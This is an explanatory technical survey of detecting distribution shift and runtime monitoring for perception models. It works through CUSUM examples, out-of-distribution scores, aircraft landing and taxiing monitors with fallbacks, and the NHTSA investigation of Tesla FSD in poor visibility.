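Suppose a pedestrian detector is wrong on 1% of frames, and its developers want to know if this rises to 3%. For now, assume that they have a correct label for every frame and that errors are independent. A wrong frame adds ln(0.03/0.01) ≈ 1.099 to the total, and a correct frame changes it by ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ −0.0204. It therefore takes about 54 correct frames to cancel one wrong frame. The average change per frame is

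before: 0.01 × 1.099 − 0.99 × 0.0204 ≈ −0.0092

after: 0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204 ≈ +0.0132

The total stays near zero while the error rate is 1% and climbs once the rate reaches 3%. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey, explains that this change of direction occurs for any two different distributions. The total climbs by an average of 0.0132 per frame. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence for the change an average frame provides.

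The developers set off an alarm when the total reaches ln(1,000) ≈ 6.91, which takes at least seven wrong frames. With this threshold, false alarms come on average no more often than once in 1,000 frames. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the average delay is roughly the threshold divided by the divergence:

6.91 / 0.0132 ≈ 525 frames

At ten frames a second, that is about 52 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel about 730 metres and the detector would get about 16 frames wrong. A larger rise is faster to detect. If the error rate jumped to 20%, the same total would reach the threshold in about 35 frames.

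The figure of 1,000 frames between false alarms is only a guaranteed minimum, and in this example it is very cautious. No driver would accept a false alarm every 1,000 frames, or 100 seconds, but a closer calculation gives an average of well over 100,000 frames, or about three hours or more. The average detection delay is slightly under 500 frames. Developers who simulate their own case may therefore be able to choose a lower threshold. Raising the guaranteed minimum from 1,000 frames to a million doubles the threshold and so roughly doubles the delay.

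In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved that CUSUM is close to the best possible method when false alarms have to be very rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes how he compared methods by their worst average delay for a given average time to a false alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains his limit on the delay in terms of evidence. Rarer false alarms require more evidence, and each observation supplies a limited amount. The paper applies the theory to false statements by language models, using 33 measurements for each token, a word or piece of a word. Each token supplies about 3.5 units of evidence, over 250 times as much as a labelled frame in the pedestrian example. With the threshold from that example, the formula gives a delay of about two tokens.

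### Correlated frames

The pedestrian calculation assumes that an error in one frame does not make an error in the next more likely. In video, it usually does. For example, if a parked van partly hides a pedestrian, the detector may miss that person in many successive frames.

Suppose errors always come in runs of seven frames. At an error rate of 1%, a run starts about once in 700 frames. Seven wrong frames add 7.7 to the total, more than the threshold of 6.91, so every run sets off an alarm even though the error rate has not changed. False alarms occur about every 70 seconds instead of every few hours, and the guaranteed minimum of 1,000 frames no longer holds.

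The developers could use only every tenth frame, so that no run counts twice. The remaining frames would be closer to independent, but collecting 525 of them would take almost nine minutes. They could also raise the threshold, but this would lengthen the delay too. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) reports that CUSUM also had difficulty detecting real shifts when successive values were positively correlated.

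A better solution is to include the correlation in the probabilities that CUSUM compares. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) does this for a simple process in which each value depends on the previous one. CUSUM performed slightly better than the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure in every case they considered. But they assumed that the engineer knows the average and the correlation both before and after the change, which is rarely true when a car enters new conditions. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated streams as an open problem.

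### When a change does harm

A sensitive test will also detect changes that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs from the other side. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which should have been random samples of the same collection. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. The p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the difference was almost certainly real, but it didn't harm the classifier.

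The p-value depends on the size of the sample as well as the size of the change, so it does not measure harm. With millions of frames, a developer can detect differences far too small to affect a car's safety. If every such difference stops the car or triggers retraining, operators will probably start to ignore the alarms.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then measuring the deployed model's accuracy on them. This requires far fewer labels than checking the whole sample. But the model may do worse on these unusual images than on the rest, so low accuracy on them signals a possible problem but doesn't give the overall error rate.

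Podkopaev and Ramdas test for harm directly. A developer first chooses a tolerance, such as a rise of five percentage points in the error rate. The method then works as follows:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled data from before deployment and calculate an upper limit for the true rate.
2. Collect labels during operation and calculate a lower limit for the error rate in use.
3. Update the lower limit as labels arrive, and raise an alarm when it exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

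Suppose the measured error rate before deployment is 10%, with an upper confidence limit of 12.5%. If the tolerance is five percentage points, the test raises an alarm when the lower confidence limit on the error rate after deployment exceeds 17.5%. This lower limit must hold at all times simultaneously, so that developers can check as often as they like and still keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a level chosen in advance.

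In an experiment on distorted handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas set a tolerance of ten points. Only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although to a person this looks like the mildest distortion. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to small photographs. The program gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and they measured how often the set included the right one. Only the densest fog consistently lowered this rate by more than five points.

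When conditions drift, the method tracks the average error rate since deployment, so a long period of low error can delay the alarm. If a detector has an error rate of 1% for 10,000 frames and 3% afterwards, its average reaches 2% only after another 10,000 frames. CUSUM avoids this delay because its total cannot fall below zero. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a similar remedy, in which a new test starts at every step and any of these tests can raise the alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a later method to the same problem and finds that the expected delay is shorter for larger rises in error.

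### Why some shifts require labels

These tests for harm need labelled data from deployment, and unlabelled inputs cannot always replace it. For example, a program might use a camera at a kerb to predict whether each person there will cross the road or wait. Half the people stand at the left end and half at the right, where there is a bus stop outside the camera's view. Of the people on the left, 90% cross, but only 10% of those on the right do, because most are waiting for a bus. The program predicts "cross" on the left and "wait" on the right, so it is wrong 10% of the time.

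The city then moves the bus stop to the left end. The same number of people stand at each end and look the same on camera, but now only 10% of those on the left cross, compared with 90% on the right. The program's error rate rises to 90%.

| | Share of people | Cross, before | Cross, after | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 50% | 90% | 10% | Cross |
| Right end | 50% | 10% | 90% | Wait |

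This is a pure concept shift, because P(y|x) has changed and P(x) has not. Any test that uses only the images, or numbers that the program calculates from them, receives data from the same distribution as before, so it must raise an alarm with the same probability. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, its chance of detecting the moved bus stop is also 5%, even with a million images. Knowing the overall fraction of people who cross would not help either, since it is one half both before and after the move.

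The change is easy to detect if the correct answer for each person is known. Each wrong prediction adds ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 to a CUSUM total designed for this change, and each correct prediction subtracts the same amount. The total passes the threshold of 6.91 after about five people on average.

In practice, the inputs often change at the same time. If the bus stop were in the camera's view, a test on the images might detect that it had moved. But the test would show only that the street looks different, and a developer would still need labels to know how many predictions are wrong.

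A small number of true labels can be enough to estimate a deployed model's error rate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines them with labels guessed by another model. Suppose the guessed labels give an error rate of 8% on unlabelled images. On a small labelled sample, they give 6%, but the true rate is 9%. The method adds the three-point difference to the 8% and estimates 11%. Poor guesses make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

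Zhang and colleagues tested their method on photographs with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error passed the allowed limit at step 600. Their method, which also used guessed labels for the unlabelled images, raised an alarm at about step 760. A method that used only the true labels did so at about step 800, so the guessed labels shortened the delay by about a fifth. A method without any true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. The researchers allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, and a stricter limit would have lengthened the delays.

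### Monitoring predictions of other road users' paths

When a program predicts where nearby cars and pedestrians will go over the next five seconds, the car can compare the predictions with the actual paths five seconds later, so human annotators aren't needed to supply the correct answers. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) uses these prediction errors to detect a shift.

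Prediction errors are strongly correlated. In three collections of real traffic, Guo and Su found that they alternate between a low mode in orderly traffic and a high mode in complicated situations. An ordinary CUSUM could mistake a busy junction for a change in conditions. Their monitor therefore learns how errors normally follow one another:

1. Pair each error with the previous one, so that the data include the switches between modes.
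2. Divide the pairs into blocks covering 50 time steps.
3. Calculate the MMD between each block and pairs from the training data.
4. Subtract 0.05, the average MMD for normal blocks, and add the result to a total that cannot fall below zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

The researchers prove that the average time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while their upper bound on the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. However, this bound is useful only for clear shifts. With blocks of 50 steps, it is finite only if the MMD after the change is above about 0.25, five times the normal average.

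To test the monitor, Guo and Su altered recorded paths by about half a metre on average and at most one metre. These changes raised the average prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. The table compares the monitor with the best of the older methods, a CUSUM with separate settings for the two modes.

| | Highway | Mixed urban | Dense urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, new monitor | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
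| AUC, older CUSUM | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| False-positive rate, new monitor | 24% | 31% | 39% |
| False-positive rate, older CUSUM | 36% | 43% | 51% |

The false-positive rates are for each method when it is set to catch 95% of shifted cases. The new monitor is better in all three settings, but it would still flag between a quarter and two-fifths of normal cases.

In one comparison, the new monitor's average delay was 17.5 time steps, compared with 26.9 for the older CUSUM. These figures are hard to convert into seconds on the road. The published algorithm makes a decision only once every 50 steps, so a worst-case average of 17.5 steps implies a version that updates more often. The researchers also give the mean time to a false alarm as about 2, without a unit. If the unit were time steps, the monitor would raise false alarms almost constantly.

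Guo and Su say that the altered paths represent the effects of hazards such as snow or a sensor failure, but the experiments include no recordings of such events. Their method has the advantage of not assuming what the shift will look like. When a rival method assumed the correct size of shift in advance, the two detected the shift about equally fast, with delays of 16.7 and 16.4 steps.

The second monitor gives a score before the future path is known. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) splits the path that a car has already observed into two halves and trains an additional network to predict the second half from the first, leaving the original prediction program unchanged. During operation, the monitor calculates the gradient of this network's error at its last layer, which indicates how strongly the layer's input would have to change to fit the observed path.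 The size of the gradient is the score, and a high score should indicate an unfamiliar situation.

On recorded drives that included new cities, rain, sleet and snow, the score had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the best earlier method. Using the size of the prediction error as the score gave an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance. An AUC of 0.71 still means that, when one normal scene is compared with one shifted scene, the normal scene scores higher 29% of the time.

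De Vita and colleagues got less consistent results on another dataset, from which they had removed left turns, right turns or fast driving during training. They report AUCs of 0.70 to 0.79, but the unfamiliar manoeuvres often produced smaller gradients than familiar ones. They suspect that training had not converged after they removed so much data. A car that issues warnings only for high scores would miss such cases.

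The score performed best in a driving simulator, where the researchers calculated it one second before a collision and compared it with scores from safe driving. The AUC was 0.999 for merging traffic, 0.958 at roundabouts and 0.961 at intersections, where the best other method reached 0.679. The calculation took three to four milliseconds, fast enough for use in a car.

Half of the test episodes ended in a collision, a far higher share than on real roads. As with the X-ray classifiers, most alarms would be false where collisions are rare. If one scene in 100,000 preceded a collision, a monitor that flagged 90% of those scenes and 5% of all others would raise more than 5,000 false alarms for each correct one.

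The two monitors also differ in which shifts they can detect. The gradient score depends only on the path so far, so it would stay the same if the bus stop moved and people at the kerb looked and moved as before. Guo and Su's monitor could detect that change because it compares predictions with what people did. But it has to wait for the outcome, and an accident may happen before it has collected enough errors to raise an alarm.

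## Runtime monitors for aircraft that land and taxi by camera

An aircraft that lands by camera has little time to collect evidence of a shift. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed for an airliner, it covers the last three nautical miles in about 77 seconds. A test on a group or stream of images could take much of that time, so a runtime monitor may have to judge each image as it arrives, without knowing the correct answer. Most monitors calculate a score that tends to be higher or lower for unfamiliar images and reject an image if its score passes a threshold.

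### Four scores for a single image

Two common scores use a classifier's output. Before a classifier gives probabilities, it calculates one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_1 to z_K into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, and a monitor rejects the image if it is too low. The energy score uses the sum itself:

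energy score = ln(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose a classifier for pedestrians, cyclists and cars gives one image the logits 6, 2 and 1, and another the logits 2, −2 and −3. The maximum softmax probability is 97.6% for both, because it depends only on the differences between the logits. The energy score is 6.02 for the first image and 2.02 for the second. If familiar images usually score about 6, an energy monitor would reject the second image even though the classifier is equally confident about both.

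A third score measures distance in feature space. Just before the logits, a network represents each image as a list of numbers, its features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the most common version, the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h contains the image's features, μ_c is their average for class c in the training data, and the matrix Σ describes how the features vary within a class. Dividing by this variation gives more weight to deviations in features that are normally stable. If two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the distance in the first and 2²/0.25 = 16 in the second.

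The fourth score, reconstruction error, comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. Engineers train the autoencoder only on familiar images, so it usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones less accurately. The score is the average squared difference between each original pixel and its rebuilt value. The score doesn't depend on classes, so it also works for a network that estimates a position.

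### How many alarms are false

Researchers often compare scores by AUROC, which is the AUC from the X-ray studies with OOD images in place of the pneumonia cases. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a monitor in use has only one, so researchers also use the false-positive rate at 95% detection. They set the threshold so that the monitor rejects 95% of OOD images, then measure the share of familiar images that it also rejects. Li and colleagues instead set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measure the share of OOD images that the monitor also accepts. The two figures can differ widely for the same monitor.

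Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms because a camera records so many frames. At 10 frames a second, a monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-positive rate of 1% produces 360 false alarms an hour, or seven or eight during the 77-second approach.

Rare OOD frames lower the share of correct alarms, just as a rare disease does. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is OOD, and the monitor detects 95% of these with a false-positive rate of 5%. An hour contains 36 OOD frames and 35,964 familiar ones, so the share of alarms that are correct is

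(0.95 × 36) / (0.95 × 36 + 0.05 × 35,964) = 34.2 / 1,832.4 ≈ 1.9%

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Engineers could require three alarms in a row before the aircraft reacts, but false alarms on successive frames are correlated in practice. If they were independent, a 1% rate would produce three in a row about once in a million frames, or once in 28 hours. Sunlight on a wet runway, however, may cause a false alarm on every frame for 36 seconds. That would account for all 360 false alarms in an hour, and the aircraft would still react.

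### Three kinds of monitor for landing

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured the benefits and costs of rejecting images in a landing task. A network finds the runway in a camera image and draws a box around it, and other software can calculate the aircraft's position from the result. The researchers distinguish three kinds of monitor:

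- An ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the stated operating conditions.
- An OOD monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data, without using the network.
- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the network's internal features or output for signs that its answer is wrong.

A model's scope is the set of inputs for which it gives the correct answer, so two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes. Under this classification, the first three scores above are OMS measures, although most researchers describe them as OOD detection. Dario and colleagues point out that unusual features can result from an unusual image or from the network processing a normal image incorrectly, and that the features alone don't show which.

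The stated conditions were clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a cone-shaped approach region. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and 4 degrees to either side, with limits on the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. The 12,212 training images came from LARD, a public collection of landing images, and were all generated with Google Earth Studio. Only 7,868 of them, about 64%, lay inside the cone. Dario and colleagues discarded the rest and used 22 runways for training and 5 for validation. A random split of the images would have put near-copies of the same view in both sets.

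They then built a simple monitor of each kind. The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits of the cone. It can't check the weather because the dataset doesn't record it. The OOD monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, number of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). It rejects the image if any of these values is in the extreme range that very few training images reached, for example the outermost 1%. The OMS monitor groups the logits from correct detections in training, draws a box around each group and rejects a new detection if its logits fall outside all the boxes.

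For the test, the researchers used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, including some from outside the cone. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, marked something else as a runway or drew an inaccurate box. A box needed an IoU of at least 0.7 with the correct one, a stricter limit than the usual 0.5. Three measures describe each monitor, all as shares of the whole test set:

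- The safety gain is the share of images on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- The residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- The availability cost is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects the image.

The last column of the table follows from the first and third.

| Monitors | Safety gain (%) | Residual hazard (%) | Availability cost (%) | Rejections where the network was wrong (%) |
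|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

(The paper also reports that the network found 78.1% of the runways. With one runway per image, this implies errors on at least 21.9% of images, so the figure doesn't quite agree with the 20.2% in the table.)

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images on which the network was wrong, but they also rejected 31.1% of the test set needlessly. If a monitor rejected images at random, the network would be wrong on 20.2% of the rejected images. The ODD and OOD monitors did barely better. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted.

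This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the stated conditions. Outside the cone there is no evidence that the network is reliable, even if its output happens to be correct.

Dario and colleagues consider the monitors complementary because their combined safety gain is nearly the sum of their individual gains. Individually, the monitors caught 23%, 20% and 20% of the errors. If they caught errors independently, all three together would catch about 51%, but they caught 48%. So the monitors catch largely different errors, but no more so than three independent monitors would. The researchers conclude that availability is still too low for a safety-critical system.

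### Fog, blur and noise on the approach

In a second experiment, the researchers applied five of Hendrycks and Dietterich's artificial corruptions to the test images, at three severities each. The ODD monitor couldn't respond to the corruptions because they didn't change the recorded position and attitude. The table shows four of the 15 conditions, again in percent of all images.

| Corruption | Network wrong | OOD: safety gain | OOD: availability cost | OMS: safety gain | OMS: availability cost |
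|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Dense fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Noise, strong | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

The OOD monitor rejected every image with strong noise, which is reasonable because the network was wrong on four out of five of them. It also rejected almost 95% of images with dense fog, although the network was right on about 71% of them. Dario and colleagues accept this loss of usable images because they expect such conditions to be rare.

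Frosted blur is more worrying. At medium severity, it nearly doubled the network's error rate, from 20.2% to 38.6%, but the OOD monitor rejected only 19.4% of these images, compared with 19.1% of uncorrupted ones. The blur evidently left the four measured properties mostly within their familiar ranges.

The OMS monitor was the most selective on ordinary images, but with strong noise it caught only about 6% of the errors. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the network, because the noise also disturbs the network's internal workings. They therefore recommend checking the input first and using the OMS monitor on the images that pass.

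### What the European regulator asks of monitoring

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance on machine learning in aviation. Dario and colleagues report that the 2024 version defines the operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component itself, including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. They add that the agency recommends that training data represent the ODD and emphasizes monitoring for out-of-distribution inputs.

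According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's guidance names three targets for a runtime monitor: the input, the output and the situation representation (the network's internal description of the scene). The paper argues that established methods cover the first two. ODD checks monitor the input, while uncertainty estimates, integrity checks and comparisons between networks monitor the output.

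For the third target, the paper proposes a monitor that checks for the internal features on which the network's estimate depends. If they are absent, the system should discard the estimate, even if the image looks normal and the network is confident. This test is more specific than the landing study's box monitor, which checks only whether the logits lie in a familiar range.

### How a wrong estimate steers an aircraft off the runway

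An aircraft still has to act after its monitor rejects an image. Hodge and colleagues say that, before deployment, developers should define the immediate response to an alert.

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) designed a monitor and its fallback together. They simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway at about 5 metres per second in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings used the camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its deviation from the runway's direction. In a demonstration with 20 runs, the estimates were good enough until rain began after 20 seconds. They then became much worse, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

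The controller steers to bring the estimated distance from the centre line to zero. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line, but the network places it 2 metres to the left. The controller steers right until the estimate reaches zero, and the aircraft is then 2 metres to the right. If the error stays constant, the aircraft will continue along this line while the estimate stays at zero. The limit in the simulation was 6 metres from the centre line, so a constant error of 7 metres would take the aircraft off the runway. An error in the estimated heading does harm more gradually. At 5 metres per second, an uncorrected deviation of 7 degrees moves the aircraft sideways by 0.61 metres every second.

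An imitation-learning policy that has drifted off course can sometimes steer back to familiar states, but steering cannot correct a shift caused by rain. Sinha and colleagues therefore consider a fallback the only reasonable response in that case.

### Keeping a safe stop available

The fallback in the taxiing experiment is to brake to a stop, using only the speed measured at the wheels, which Sinha and colleagues assume remains accurate. Braking is safe only if the aircraft stops before it crosses the edge of the runway. They ensure this with model predictive control, in which a controller plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Each second, it does the following:

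1. It takes the network's estimate and treats every position within 1.3 metres of it, and every heading within 7 degrees, as possible.
2. It plans a normal path and a braking manoeuvre that both begin with the same step.
3. It accepts the plan only if the braking manoeuvre would keep the aircraft on the runway from every possible starting position and heading.
4. It carries out the shared first step.
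5. If the monitor then raises an alarm, it completes the braking manoeuvre it has already planned.

Because the manoeuvre was ready before the alarm, it doesn't depend on the estimate that the monitor has just rejected.

In a rough calculation, if the aircraft brakes evenly from 5 metres per second to a stop in five seconds, it travels 12.5 metres, and a heading error of 7 degrees moves it about 1.5 metres sideways over that distance. Adding the possible position error of 1.3 metres gives 2.8 metres, so the estimated position must be within about 3.2 metres of the centre line when braking begins. As the aircraft approaches that limit, the controller has to steer back or slow down while the estimates are still reliable. Wider error limits would restrict normal driving further, and narrower ones would trigger the fallback more often.

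An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it needs a different fallback. Sinha and colleagues also simulated a landing drone whose fallback was to climb away. When the drone's vision failed, their controller flew it to a safe height, while a controller without a fallback plan crashed it.

In another simulation, the fallback was to land, but the drone had to cross a road where landing was unsafe. The paper's controller slowed the drone and crossed only after finding a path that would allow a landing on the far side. A second controller, which looked for a landing place only after the vision had failed, landed on the road. Both drone examples assumed a perfect monitor, so they tested only the planning.

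### Setting the alarm from recorded failures

For the taxiing aircraft, the monitor uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the clear-morning images. To set its threshold, Sinha and colleagues recorded 100 runs, each with a one-in-three chance that bad conditions such as darkness, rain, snow or motion blur developed. The simulator supplied the true position, so the researchers could trigger the fallback as soon as the error in a position estimate exceeded the limits, and they recorded the monitor's score at that moment.

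Their method, conformal prediction, sets the threshold by ranking these scores. Suppose the recorded runs contain 30 failures, and the monitor raises an alarm at any score at or above the third-lowest of the 30 failure scores. If a later failure arises under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the failure only if its score takes one of the lowest three places, which has a probability of 3/31, or 9.7%. Successive images in a run are correlated, but this doesn't affect the result because the ranking uses only one score per run.

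In general, if the estimate fails, the probability that the monitor has given no alarm by then is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + d

where δ is a tolerance that the developers choose and n is the number of recorded failures. The last term, d, is the largest difference between the probabilities that any event has in the recorded failures and in those met in use. With 30 failures, no difference in conditions and an overall limit of 10%, δ is 10% − 1/31, or about 6.8%.

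This bound holds even if the monitor's score is poor. With a useless score, the monitor would stay within the limit by raising alarms almost constantly. But a strict limit requires many recorded failures. The developers need more than 19 for a limit of 5%, and about a million for a limit of one in a million.

Developers also can't measure d in advance at an airport where they have recorded no failures. If d is 0.2, the limit of 10% becomes 30%. The full guarantee therefore holds only if there is no shift between calibration and use, although the monitor is meant to protect the aircraft from a shift.

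In 900 test runs under the same mixture of conditions, the share of missed failures stayed within the bound for every tolerance. Even with an overall limit of 5%, the monitor almost never triggered the fallback when the estimates stayed within their limits throughout a run. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where the fallback triggered, the aircraft would have failed without it.

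These false alarms are counted per run, with one control decision a second, so their rate can't be compared with a rate per camera frame. Every run began in clear conditions, and the bad weather built up over five seconds, so the controller had reliable estimates for its first plans. Once the fallback has begun, the method cannot return to normal operation.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

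Sinha and colleagues set their threshold using actual errors in the estimated position. Researchers often test a monitor only on whether it can tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that such a test can give a false sense of safety.

They first point out that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images is arbitrary. When they increased the brightness of small photographs by factors of 2, 3 and 4, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. A monitor that rejected every image at double brightness would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

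They then calculated what a perfect OOD detector would achieve, using 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks for each. Even when the unfamiliar images showed novel classes, on which the network is always wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors were on familiar images. The figures were worse for covariate shifts and adversarial changes.

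The share of errors that an OOD detector misses also depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a network is right on 94% of familiar images, and one image in 1,000 shows a novel class. In every 1,000 images, the network makes about 60 errors on familiar images and one on the novel image. A perfect OOD detector would flag only the novel image and miss the other 60 or so errors.

Guérin and colleagues therefore propose judging monitors by how many of the network's errors they catch. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, adopts this standard. The standard also suggests a way to improve monitors. When Guérin and colleagues excluded misclassified training images from the data for a box monitor, it caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and the share of its alarms that were correct barely changed. The landing study's box monitor uses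 the same technique.

Guérin also co-wrote the landing study, whose results partly answer his earlier objection. Its OMS monitor was designed to detect errors directly but missed most of them in noisy images, while the simple input check caught them all. So designers may still need to detect unfamiliar images, even if they judge a monitor by the errors it catches.

### Whether a system can learn to detect the unfamiliar

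A detector usually has to learn from familiar images alone and then recognize unfamiliar ones of any kind. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Fang and colleagues that this task cannot be learned in a number of settings. Learning here means that, with enough training examples, the detector will very probably come close to the best possible performance.

The simplest obstacle is overlap. If some images taken in light fog look exactly like hazy images from the training set, a detector that receives only the image must accept both or reject both, so it will make errors however much data it has.

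Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several such impossibility theorems but note that the theorems' conditions may not hold in some practical cases. They also state conditions under which detection can be learned. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. Even under that definition, detection cannot be learned in some cases, including some without any overlap.

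These theorems rule out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input, but not one that detects rain on a runway from camera images. Sinha and colleagues avoid the general problem by recording failures in the conditions they expect, so their guarantee covers only those conditions.

### Whether the usual scores answer the right question

Li and colleagues object that training a classifier does not require it to learn what distinguishes its own classes from everything else. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the features that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks are much the same in dogs.

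Scores based on logits have a different weakness because they measure uncertainty about which known class is correct. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar photograph that contains two objects and confident about an unfamiliar one that strongly resembles a single class. On average across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

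Modelling the familiar images directly doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose a measurement x is normally distributed with variance 1, centred on 0 for familiar images and on 2 for unfamiliar ones. At x = −2, the familiar density is only 0.054, so a monitor that rejects improbable values may reject it, even though it is about 400 times as probable under the familiar distribution as under the unfamiliar one. At x = 1, the familiar density is 0.242, so the monitor is more likely to accept it, although both distributions make it equally probable. The correct decision depends on the ratio of the two densities, and the developer doesn't know the density for unfamiliar images.

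Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks with more varied training data do better. But even for the largest network they tested, a classifier trained on the network's features for both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully distinguish the two, and its AUROC was more than 5 points below a perfect score.

Calibration on real failures partly answers this objection. Sinha and colleagues only need the reconstruction error to rise when the position estimate fails, even if it misses other unfamiliar inputs. They can measure whether the error rises with those failures in the conditions they have recorded.

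Remedies that train on unfamiliar examples have a similar limit. Training a network to be uncertain on such images improved detection in most of Li and colleagues' tests, but it lowered accuracy on images with covariate shifts by over 10%. They also trained a network to recognize keyboards, porcupines and an extra class for "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Li and colleagues doubt that developers can choose representative examples for autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar inputs are different each time.

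## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary roads, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system can't handle a situation. FSD observes the road only through cameras. A degradation detection system is meant to detect when the camera images have become too poor and warn the driver. It is a runtime monitor like the one on the taxiing aircraft, but the fallback is the driver instead of a computer that applies the brakes.

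The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility on October 17, 2024, covering about 2.4 million cars. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. According to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026), the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. NHTSA has not established a defect and refers only to an "alleged" one in its documents.

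The allegation has also narrowed. The allegation in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) was that FSD failed to detect or respond properly to reduced visibility. Since March 2026, the allegation has been that the degradation detection system fails to recognize the problem and warn the driver. The investigation excludes conditions that wipers and headlights can deal with, such as ordinary rain and darkness.

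### Nine crashes

NHTSA's investigation started with four crashes. In one, in November 2023, a Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian. The other three involved Model 3 cars, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) listed nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured.

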